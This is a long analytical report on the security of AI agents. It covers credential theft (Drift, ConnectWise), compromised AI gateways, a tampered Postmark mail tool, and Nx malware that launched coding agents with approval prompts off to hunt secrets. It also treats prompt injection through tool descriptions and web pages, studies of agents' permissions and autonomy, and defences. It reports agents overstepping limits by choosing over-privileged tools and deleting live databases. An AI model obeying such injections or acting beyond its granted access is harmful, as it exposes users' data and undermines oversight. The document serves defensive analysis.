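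Persistence is a broad category that includes EchoLeak, because the malicious email stayed in the mailbox until a search retrieved it. A false memory that loads in every conversation is much closer to what security analysts mean by persistence in malware.

Attacks in the review became more elaborate over time. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the twelve from 2024 and fifteen of the twenty-one since. Brodt and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat has matured. But they chose prominent cases, most of them by researchers, who have good reason to publish new kinds of attack. The trend is therefore better evidence of what the products now allow than of what criminals do with them.

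The review doesn't separate real attacks from demonstrations, but every case in it that involved reconnaissance, persistence, command and control or lateral movement was a demonstration by researchers. The two cases of command and control were a 2024 demonstration in which instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new orders from a web page, and Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that the security company Varonis published in January 2026.

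Real losses have involved fewer stages. In November 2024, someone posing as an administrator persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. The attack involved initial access, privilege escalation and an action on objective. Brodt and colleagues call it the first real-world financial impact of promptware, although Freysa was a public game in which people competed to talk the agent out of its money. They also mention AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent that lost about $100,000 in March 2025. According to the headline of the news report they cite, that loss came from unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, so the attacker didn't have to hide instructions in something the agent read.

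There is some evidence of the other stages outside research. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender security team, about recommendations planted in assistants' memories, as a sign that memory poisoning is practical. The Nx malware used victims' AI tools to look for secrets, which resembles reconnaissance, though it arrived as an ordinary software package. Brodt and colleagues' review stops in January 2026, so it doesn't cover any later attacks that may have gone further.

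Attackers may also have little need for the later stages of promptware if an agent can run programs. In demonstrations against the coding agent Devin and Claude's computer-use feature, injected text led the agent to run conventional malware. The malware then gave the attacker remote control of the machine without further involving the model.

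## What does an attacker gain by stealing an agent's credentials or tampering with its tools?

Even the attacks that ended in ordinary malware began by getting a model to do something it shouldn't. An attacker with an agent's stolen credentials can skip that step and make calls without the model, so complete resistance to prompt injection wouldn't protect against this kind of theft.

An attacker who steals an agent's tokens can access whatever those tokens allow for as long as they stay valid. OAuth services commonly issue an access token, which opens the service and often expires within hours, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets its holder obtain new access tokens. An attacker with a refresh token may therefore be able to keep returning until someone revokes it. But the attacker has to search the data and decide what is valuable without the agent's help.

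Tampering with a tool usually gives an attacker less than stealing the agent's credentials. A tool that sends email receives the recipient, subject and text from the agent, and often holds a credential for the mail service too. A malicious version can copy all of this and then send the email exactly as the agent asked. It then accurately reports that the email was sent, which gives the model and its user no sign that anything is wrong.

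### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each connection needed an OAuth token, and Salesloft held its customers' tokens.

In 2025, intruders stole the tokens that Drift, Salesloft's chat agent, used to access its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then entered Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an affected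 customer, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

The intruders also had tokens for other services. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, on 9 August they opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift's email feature. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then told Drift's customers to treat the tokens for every Drift integration as compromised. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled Drift's link to Workspace. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the app was removed from Salesforce's marketplace. These steps ended the intruders' access through Drift, but any password they had already found in the exported records would have worked until its owner changed it.

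Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially impacted organisations. Some of them may have had a token stolen without losing any data. Google's report refers questions about the impact on particular companies to Salesloft and its customers.

This was a real, large-scale attack, and people often cite it as evidence that AI agents are dangerous. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* calls Drift a "third-party AI agent", whereas Google's report calls it a third-party application. Google's term is a better guide to what went wrong, because the intruders didn't need to type anything into the chat window, and a simple web form that sent enquiries to Salesforce would have needed a similar token. Drift's role as an agent mattered only indirectly, because it handled both chat and email and so had a reason to hold tokens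 for both.

The attack was valuable mainly because one supplier held the tokens of so many customers. Suppose that breaking into one customer costs an attacker $1,000 and yields $2,000. Attacking all 700 separately would make a profit of $700,000. If breaking into the supplier costs 100 times as much, or $100,000, a single intrusion would yield $1.4 million, for a profit of $1.3 million. These costs and yields are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any supplier that stores its customers' credentials, whether or not it sells AI.

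### Why attackers look for AI gateways

Companies that use several AI models often put a gateway between their own programs and the firms that supply the models. The gateway stores a key for each supplier, sends each request to the right one and tracks the cost. Without a gateway, a company with ten applications that each use three suppliers may have thirty copies of its keys in ten places. With one, it needs only three keys in one place, and the applications can use restricted keys that the gateway issues. An attacker then has less to gain from breaking into an application than from breaking into the gateway, which holds the keys for all three suppliers.

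Microsoft (2026) examined a break-in at LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Besides the suppliers' keys, a LiteLLM gateway may hold or be able to retrieve:

- its own master keys
- records of the keys it has issued
- the details needed to connect to a database
- the rules that decide where requests go.

An intruder who can run commands on the gateway is therefore close to all of these. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have queried LiteLLM for its master key while it was running, so the files on disk won't show a defender everything an intruder could have taken.

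In a November 2026 post on Amazon's security blog, Moses describes requests that show how attackers look for API keys. Amazon's decoy servers captured them between 3 October and 5 November from agents running on ARTEX, the attackers' framework. The decoys looked like popular services for reaching language models, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A model needs the history of a task to choose the next step, so an agent that sends its requests to a decoy also sends its notes. These notes included the operators' instructions and the agents' records of earlier work.

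In the largest campaign, the agents found AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used models billed to stolen keys to look for more keys. The operators told the agents to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. This instruction is good evidence that the attackers cared about access, because they wrote it for their own use.

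The evidence that they preferred gateways to other targets is weaker. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that they prioritized gateways that could store keys for several suppliers. This is plausible, since one break-in could yield several keys. But the same article says the activity ran until mid-November, which conflicts with Amazon's date of 5 November. Cybernews reports that the hundreds of targets in the agents' records included gateways and programs for building AI applications, which shows that the attackers sought gateways but not that they prioritized them.

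Amazon also could not verify the results that the agents claimed on systems outside its monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. A language model's output may describe a success that never happened, so the number of named targets is weak evidence of the number of victims.

### What a gateway's keys can open

A thief who steals a key for a model supplier can run up a bill in the owner's name, but normally can't use the key to open the owner's mailbox or change the owner's customer records. Amazon's main campaign was therefore largely a theft of computing services, and the stolen keys carried much less authority than an agent's token for a company's email would have.

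Some intruders make even less use of the AI. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (July 2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM server in Amazon's cloud. The server had permission to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but the intruders used it to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on any rented server. Microsoft's case studies describe a similar attack on Kestra, a program that schedules and runs automated jobs. The intruders looked for secrets, collected data and quickly made money from the computing power.

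A gateway that also connects models to tools is more like an agent, and an intruder who compromises it might get into a database or a file store as well as a model account. Based on Wiz's findings, eSecurity Planet advises a company with a compromised gateway to check every credential, MCP connection and other service the gateway could reach. The intruder might also be able to change a model's replies on their way back to an agent. Because a tool call is part of a reply, the intruder could add one, and the agent's host program would carry it out as though the model had written it.

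That would be a serious way to take over an agent without fooling the model. Stealing keys is simpler, though, and a stolen key is easy to use or sell. The break-ins also relied on familiar mistakes. Columbus Post reports that the methods in Amazon's records included default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws.

### The mail tool that copied every message

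Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated emails, such as receipts and password resets. In 2025, a developer with no connection to the company used Postmark's name to publish an MCP server that let agents send email through the service. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. In September, the developer released a version that blind-copied each email to a mailbox the developer controlled.

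This attack did not depend on the model. If a user asked an agent to send a customer an invoice, the agent would write a correct email and pass it to the tool, which would then add the extra recipient. A filter for injected instructions would have found none, and an approval screen showing the agent's draft would have listed only the intended recipient.

Koi Security discovered the change and estimated that it affected about 300 organisations, assuming that people were actively using about a fifth of the roughly 1,500 copies downloaded each week. The developer then removed the package from the public registry, but anyone who had already installed it still had to delete it.

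The developer received only the emails sent through this tool. Some could have been very sensitive, since a password-reset email can let a stranger into an account. But the tool had no access to the user's other mail or files unless the agent included them in a message. It needed a key for the user's Postmark account to work, so a version designed to steal more could have taken that too.

An ordinary program that sent email through a malicious software library would have had the same problem, but the malicious code can collect a wider range of material from an agent because the agent decides what to send. A shop's receipt program sends only receipts, while an agent may use its mail tool to send a contract one day and a list of salaries the next.

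A tampered tool can reach beyond the data the agent passes to it if it also misleads the model. Zenity demonstrated this with an agent that handled sales leads. The attacker replaced an MCP server with a malicious version whose description contained an injection, which made the agent send all new leads to the attacker's storage. A second injection, in the tool's output, made the agent encrypt the leads in the company's own customer database. This was a vendor's demonstration, and it assumed the attacker could already deploy a new version of the server. This method also lacks the main advantage of the Postmark attack, because the model might notice the injection and refuse.

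### Malware that used the developer's own agents

The August 2025 attack on Nx's software-building tools became known as "s1ngularity", after the GitHub repositories that the malware created to hold what it stole. The malware created them in the victims' own accounts and made them public, so other people could also take the secrets until GitHub hid the repositories. The registry that distributed the malicious versions of Nx removed them within hours.

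When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected access tokens and other secrets. It also checked for three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. If the script found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and instructed it to search the computer for files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets.

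The script was running under the developer's account and could already read any file the developer could, so the agents gave the attackers no new permissions. The agents made the search more flexible. A conventional script looks for the file names and patterns its author thought of, while an agent can follow a general description of what is valuable and recognise an unusual file that fits it. A language model likewise outperformed a conventional scanner in Carlini and colleagues' search of Enron's email. The agents also ran on the victim's subscription, so the attackers did not have to pay for them.

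This help was unreliable because some of the agents refused. A stolen token works whatever the thief intends, but an agent has to understand a request to carry it out, and may recognise it as theft. The Nx attackers could turn off the approval prompts, which are part of the program around the model, but this didn't undo the model's training. Their script therefore also collected secrets by conventional means, so when an agent refused, they missed only the extra files it might have found.

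Later, in May and June 2026, package worms misused the files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. These files may contain standing instructions, a list of tool servers to connect to, or commands to run whenever a session starts. A package worm is malware that spreads through shared software, typically by stealing a developer's publishing token and using it to release infected versions of their packages.

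By adding a command to a configuration file, such a worm can run the attacker's code again even after the developer has deleted the infected package. If the developer shares the file with the rest of the project, the command may also run on colleagues' machines. The host program runs the command itself, so the model has no chance to refuse. Like other injected text, an instruction written for the model is less certain to work.

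Code editors had this weakness before coding agents existed, because some of their settings files can also start programs. Since 2021, Microsoft's popular editor Visual Studio Code has asked users whether they trust a folder before it lets such files start programs. Coding agents add more files for developers to check, and those files can look like harmless notes.

### Ordinary applications with the same keys

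Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes a campaign that makes a useful comparison because the stolen credentials belonged to ordinary applications, not agents. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which are in effect passwords for programs and which developers sometimes publish by accident with their code. An attacker with such a secret could sign in as the application and act inside the company's tenant, its own section of Microsoft's cloud. Agents working for the attackers then took various further actions in the organisations they had entered.

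The victims' applications had standing permission to act without a person present, so all of this could happen without an AI agent. That kind of permission also makes an agent's credentials valuable. A single application's secret can give an attacker access to several companies' systems at once.

In Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, an attacker who steals the credential for a supplier's application can sign in as that application wherever customers have granted it access. The supplier registers the application once and keeps its credential. Each customer that approves the application gets a local record, called a service principal, that sets out what the application may do in that customer's tenant (its own Entra ID environment). *Principal Problems* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in a breach at ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT service firms, one stolen credential gave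 access to more than 100 tenants.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which Cybernews describes as aligned with the Chinese state. Published tenant counts differ widely. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the compromise, which affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". IBTimes UK says this figure counts tenants where the attackers tried to sign in, not confirmed breaches. Robinson's lower figure would fit that explanation if most attempts failed.

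In both the ConnectWise and Drift attacks, a supplier held credentials that its customers had approved, and the attackers used them to enter the customers' accounts without deceiving anyone at those companies. A backup service may be a better target than a sales chat agent, because it has to read everything it backs up, while the chat agent needs only part of a company's data.

Ordinary cloud keys can give an attacker just as much access. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an attack in November 2025 that began with credentials left in public storage on Amazon's cloud. The intruders repeatedly changed a small program that ran there until they had taken over an account with full administrative rights. They then moved through 19 identities. The attackers used their own AI to work faster, but their access came from the exposed credentials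 and the permissions attached to them.

### One more holder of keys

Stealing an agent's credentials usually gives an attacker the same kind of access as stealing another program's. It gives the attacker more access when the agent holds keys that would otherwise be spread across several programs, as may happen with a gateway that connects to both models and tools. If a company replaces an old program with an agent and gives it the same narrow access, stealing its credentials is no more rewarding than before.

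An agent that holds credentials adds some risk even if it is no more likely to leak them than any other program. If a company has 50 programs that hold credentials, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. Adding ten agents with the same chance of a leak would raise it to about 45%. Ten more conventional programs would have the same effect, but companies are adding agents quickly, and employees can often connect one to a mailbox or file store without asking the people who keep track of credentials.

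The expected loss rises faster if the agents also hold more keys. If a leak from an ordinary program exposes one system and a leak from an agent exposes six, leaks from the 50 ordinary programs expose an average of 0.5 systems a year, and leaks from the ten agents expose 0.6. In this invented company, the agents are a sixth of the programs that hold credentials but cause more than half of the expected exposure, even if no one sends them a malicious instruction.

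## How much authority do deployed agents hold, and how often are they attacked?

Companies rarely publish their agents' permissions, so it is hard to check how many systems a typical agent can reach. Researchers have mostly had to study what is public, such as the tools developers release for agents and the servers that offer those tools over the internet.

### Tools that can act as well as read

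In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined the 177,436 MCP tools that Surapani and colleagues cite. Stein collected servers from Smithery, a public registry, and from GitHub projects that described themselves as MCP servers and had at least one star. A language model removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers from 73,338 candidates. The model also sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

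About 36% of the tools can change something, 51% only read, and 13% analyse. An agent can do damage with just one tool that can change something, and 11,174 of the servers (58%) have at least one.

The tools that people download are more powerful than the average published tool. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools make an agent's reach hard to measure because a single listed permission may cover everything the user's account can do. Stein also found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

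Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a server with twenty tools and the agent only reads a calendar, all twenty still count. Many downloads probably come from developers trying something out. The data also leave out private tools and the connectors people switch on inside ChatGPT or Claude, which many office workers use to give an agent access to their mail. Stein's figures are good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that act, but they don't show how many systems a typical company's agent can reach.

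Some tools can be used without first compromising an agent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% of them offered their tools without requiring a credential. The researchers could test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, though some of those used another kind of key. It also found 687 tools, across a pool of 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run commands and required no credential. This second result is more worrying because strangers who can run commands on a server may be able to take over the machine, whereas open access to a weather forecast does no harm.

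### Permissions held and permissions needed

To measure least privilege, a researcher has to know both what an agent may do and what its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example in which a developer connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of access token and asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository. The task requires two read tools in that repository, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the developer can access.

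The developer could issue a narrower token, but the next task might be fixing a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues use this case to explain why people give agents broad access. The set-up is common, but one example isn't enough to estimate how much excess authority agents hold on average.

Agents also tend to use privileges they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The needless use of the command line in Goel's experiment was therefore not unique to one model.

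*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent a particular job. One public skill logs a user's working sessions and charts them. Its instructions also tell the agent to collect details of the computer and its command history and send them to an outside recipient.

The researchers collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces. Their program mapped the steps in each skill, picked out actions that didn't fit its stated purpose, and generated requests that a user might make. It then checked whether the request permitted the suspicious action, and reran the skill without that action to see whether the task still succeeded. By this test, 6,590 skills (9.6%) did more than at least one task required.

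The true share may be lower. Wu and colleagues tested their program on 200 skills, half of them over-privileged, and it scored 94.5% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. If the errors were evenly split, the program wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the skills that were not over-privileged. In a marketplace where most skills are not over-privileged, false alarms at that rate would make up more than half of the 6,590, and the true share would be nearer 5%. However, the test covers only what a skill does, and even a well-behaved skill may run inside an agent that has access to the user's whole computer.

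Ordinary software also holds permissions it doesn't need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) analysed 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but an automated analysis found that the applications needed only 1,896. These totals overstate the typical excess because developers often use wildcards, which grant every permission of a given type at once. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and just under half of the applications accounted for all of the excess. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that its customers' cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

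These figures count different things, so they can't show whether agents or conventional programs hold more unnecessary authority. They do show that conventional programs also have excess permissions. An attacker who wanted only an over-privileged target had many to choose from before agents existed.

### How often agents act without approval

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much authority deployed agents hold, drawn from its own customers. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

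Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had switched from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That works only if they are watching, and few people will watch a screen for the length of the longest runs. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

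Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for simple work.

These numbers are reassuring, but Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. "Involved in some way" also covers much more than approving the call. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files all day counts for more than an agent that pays one large invoice. The irreversible actions, at 0.8% of the sample, still number about 8,000.

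The February figures are already out of date for coding agents because vendors have changed the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which doesn't ask the user about every action, the default on most Claude Code plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). It had found that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. The code editor Cursor has made a similar change for new users. In Cursor's version, a small model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user, and only about 7% of conversations now interrupt the user, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

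Both companies sell the products they describe, and their figures come mainly from programmers. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. An agent in a finance department may work under much stricter rules or no rules at all, and we can't tell from these studies which is more common.

### What the OWASP incidents count

In August, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks, published its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first, and "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. An application has excessive agency when it has so many functions or permissions, or so much freedom to use them, that unexpected or manipulated output from its model can lead it to do damage.

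For this edition the project also used incident data. It gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, according to Cyber Security News, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The incidents accounted for roughly 25% of the ranking and a practitioner vote for the other 75%.

With those weights, a risk with many votes can easily rank above one with a much stronger record of incidents. Suppose, as a simplification, that each risk gets one score out of ten for votes and another for incidents. A risk with ten for votes and zero for incidents gets 7.5 overall, while a risk with six for votes and ten for incidents gets 7.0.

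Prompt injection seems to have benefited in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be true, but it is also possible that criminals seldom use injection because older methods still work, or that victims don't realise a strange email caused an odd payment. The incident counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

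The evidence for excessive agency looks stronger. Michael Bargury, of Zenity, says in a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on this risk. He also says that no earlier edition weighed the vote against a large body of incidents, so the change of method could explain some of the rise from sixth to third.

Excessive agency can cause an incident without an attacker. Stein mentions working agents that mistakenly deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Claw Times, a news site, reports that an OWASP round-up from early 2026 also applied the label to a case in which criminals ran the AI themselves, using Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The ranking therefore supports the view that agents often have too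 much authority, but it is poor evidence of how often outsiders have exploited that authority.

Public databases are also biased toward flaws that researchers find in products, which usually get recorded whether or not anyone ever exploits them. A company that loses money through its own misconfigured agent may have no reason to tell anyone.

### Injections on the open web

Researchers can also look for attacks by searching for the text attackers leave behind. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They looked for phrases typical of injections, had a language model judge whether each passage belonged on its page, then checked the results by hand.

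Most of the initial matches were false alarms, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. A security product that counts such matches without checking them would greatly overcount attacks.

Much of what remained was not malicious. Some site owners hid jokes that changed an assistant's tone, or asked AI systems to add context to their summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over a competitor's, or tried to keep AI away, in one case by sending it to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and found little sign that anyone was using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

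The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for differences in the size of the monthly archives. Four months is a short period, and a few people copying the same text onto many pages could produce that increase.

The scan could only find injections that used familiar wording on public pages. It missed most social media, anything behind a login, and all the email, support tickets and shared documents that an attacker would use to target a particular company. A skilled attacker would probably choose one of those channels, since an injection on a public page works only if the right agent happens to visit. The low sophistication that Google found may therefore be typical only of the open web.

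The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on websites. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated sites, which suggests some people are using shared tools.

In one real attempt that Unit 42 has described in more detail, a website used 24 injection techniques at once in December 2025 to get past an AI system that screens advertisements, according to AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*. The attacker evidently put a good deal of effort into getting an advertisement accepted. Like the shops that want an assistant to recommend them, this attacker wanted a favourable decision from an AI system, rather than control of an agent in order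 to use its mailbox and files.

Google suggests that attackers have held back because injection was difficult and hijacked systems often failed to carry out the malicious task. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The explanation fits the evidence well. The prediction is reasonable, but a 32% rise from an unknown starting point is weak evidence for it.

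### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Laboratory results, hidden text on websites and actual thefts are different kinds of evidence about the threat, but accounts of it often list them together without distinguishing them. Sorting the best-known cases by kind of evidence makes the threat easier to understand.

| Evidence | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by researchers | EchoLeak, the ServiceNow agents, AgentForger, AgentJacking | The attack worked on a real product, with no reported theft by criminals |
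| Attempts in the wild | Injections on public web pages, the advertising filter, recommendations planted in assistants' memories | Somebody tried, usually with no known result |
| Losses through prompt injection | Freysa | $47,000, in a public game |
| Losses through stolen credentials or tampered tools | Drift, the false Postmark tool, Nx | Intruders took data or secrets, with hundreds of organisations thought to be affected |

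The table has very little evidence on injection. Freysa's players messaged the agent directly, so no confirmed loss in the table began with indirect injection, the attack that worries security researchers most.

Stein writes that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such losses can also occur without injection, as in the theft through AIXBT's dashboard.

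There are good reasons to think the true number of losses is higher. Logs often record a hijacked agent's actions as its user's own, and an investigator who finds an unexplained bank transfer may blame a stolen password. But the same uncertainty applies to every attack that leaves few traces, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that there were many hidden thefts.

By contrast, the losses from stolen credentials and tampered tools are large and well documented. Those attacks would have worked in much the same way against conventional software, as the Drift token theft showed. In publicly known cases so far, criminals have profited far more from taking the keys and data connected to agents than from getting agents to follow malicious instructions.

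Surveys of companies don't reliably measure how often agents are attacked. A manager who reports "a security incident involving an AI agent" may mean that an attacker took it over, that an employee pasted a secret into it, or that it deleted the wrong folder. Many surveys also come from vendors that sell protection against the threats they ask about. Breach-cost studies such as IBM's annual report measure costs more carefully, but they cover only companies that have had a breach, so they can't estimate the chance that a given agent will be attacked. A higher average cost among companies that use AI might also only mean that larger companies use more of it.

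### What would test the claim

The most direct test would compare losses from compromised agents with losses from compromised conventional accounts that have the same access. If the agents had wider access, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of permissions, and the sceptic already accepts that permissions matter.

Measuring the risk from agents requires knowing how often they are compromised as well as the average loss per compromise. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 procurement agents and 10,000 employee accounts, all with access to finance, email and contracts. In one year, attackers take over 50 of the agents, at an average loss of $40,000, and 100 of the accounts, at an average loss of $30,000. Each compromised agent costs more, but the loss per agent deployed is $200 and the loss per account is $300. To calculate the loss per agent deployed, the insurer needs to know how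 many agents its customers run, and many companies don't know this themselves.

The insurer would also need to record how each attack began. If attackers used stolen keys to compromise most of the 50 agents, the losses would be weak evidence of whether reading strangers' text makes an agent a better target.

Even perfect loss data would measure what victims lost, which can differ greatly from what attackers gained. A decoy experiment could reveal more about attackers' preferences. A researcher could put the same false records behind an agent and an ordinary account, make both equally easy to find, and see which one intruders try first and how long they persist. Attackers have targeted Amazon's decoys, but those imitated services for accessing language models and had no company mailbox behind them.

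Stein counted tools, OWASP counted incidents and Google counted web pages. None of them recorded losses for matched agents and accounts, so their studies can't show that a compromised agent is worth more than a compromised account. Insurers and breach investigators are most likely to have the necessary data, but they would need to start recording whether an agent was involved, what it could access and how the attacker got in.

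## Which limits on an agent's authority reduce the damage, and what do they cost?

A company can limit the harm a compromised agent does without knowing how often attackers will target the agent. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that these limits have to be outside the model, because a model can tell its owner's words from a stranger's only by their content, which an attacker can imitate. Training therefore can't guarantee safety, though a well-trained model may fail only rarely. Ordinary software outside the model can block a harmful action even when an attacker has completely fooled the model.

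### Credentials that open less and expire sooner

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. Surapani and colleagues describe a version in which an agent starts with a credential that proves only which program it is. When the agent proposes a payment, a separate service checks the user, the company's policy and the payment details before issuing a token for that payment.

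Short credential lifetimes mainly limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A credential stolen at a random point in its lifetime has, on average, half of that lifetime left, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. But an expiry time wouldn't stop a thief who also had a refresh token, or who remained inside the system that received each new token.

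Narrow permissions also limit what an injected instruction can do. Goel recommends tokens that give an agent no more authority than the person who set the task. Then an employee couldn't use a shared company assistant to read code they aren't allowed to open. But the company has to run the service that issues the tokens, and a token that is too narrow can interrupt legitimate work.

It is also hard to make a token match a task. A published extension to OAuth lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction, but Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted way to express the purpose of a task so that a mail service or database could check it. A token with an expiry time may also stay valid after the task has ended or expire halfway through.

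An agent that works in a user's browser may have no access token of its own to restrict. It acts in the user's logged-in session, so the application treats its actions as the user's. In The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), the security vendor Token Security describes how it restricted its own browser agent. The agent can only read dashboards, doesn't fill in secret fields, and needs the user's approval to save anything. Token Security could impose these limits because it controls both the agent and the application. A company that lets an outside agent use its customer database rarely controls both.

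### A check at every tool call

A company can also have a program approve or block every tool call. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the company lists the possible actions and the kinds of value each takes. The model proposes an action from the list, and a checker that contains no language model compares it with the company's policy. If the policy allows the action, other trusted software makes the call.

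For the procurement agent, one action might be to approve a payment, given a supplier, an order number and an amount. The checker could refuse any payment that exceeds the order or goes to an account missing from the supplier's record. An email's wording can't change that decision, because the checker doesn't read the email. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem that the model can never cause a forbidden action follows almost directly from their assumptions that the checker works correctly and that every call goes through it.

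Checking each call also prevents an old decision from staying in force after circumstances change. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling component and uses those permissions to reach account-management functions. Checking again at each call would give the company a chance to refuse the attacker's requests.

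Surapani and colleagues recommend putting checks in several places, because a single checker may lack context or be bypassed. In their example, a calendar agent reads an invitation asking for the user's salary information to be emailed to an outside address. A checker at the mail service has only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A checker in the agent's host program can also use the fact that the agent has read an untrusted invitation, but a call that takes another route may bypass it.

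A thief with a stolen credential can call the service directly and bypass a checker in the host program, so a check against theft has to be at the service or at a gateway that the service requires callers to use. Neither position helps much against a tampered tool. The false Postmark server, for example, received ordinary requests to send email and then added a hidden recipient.

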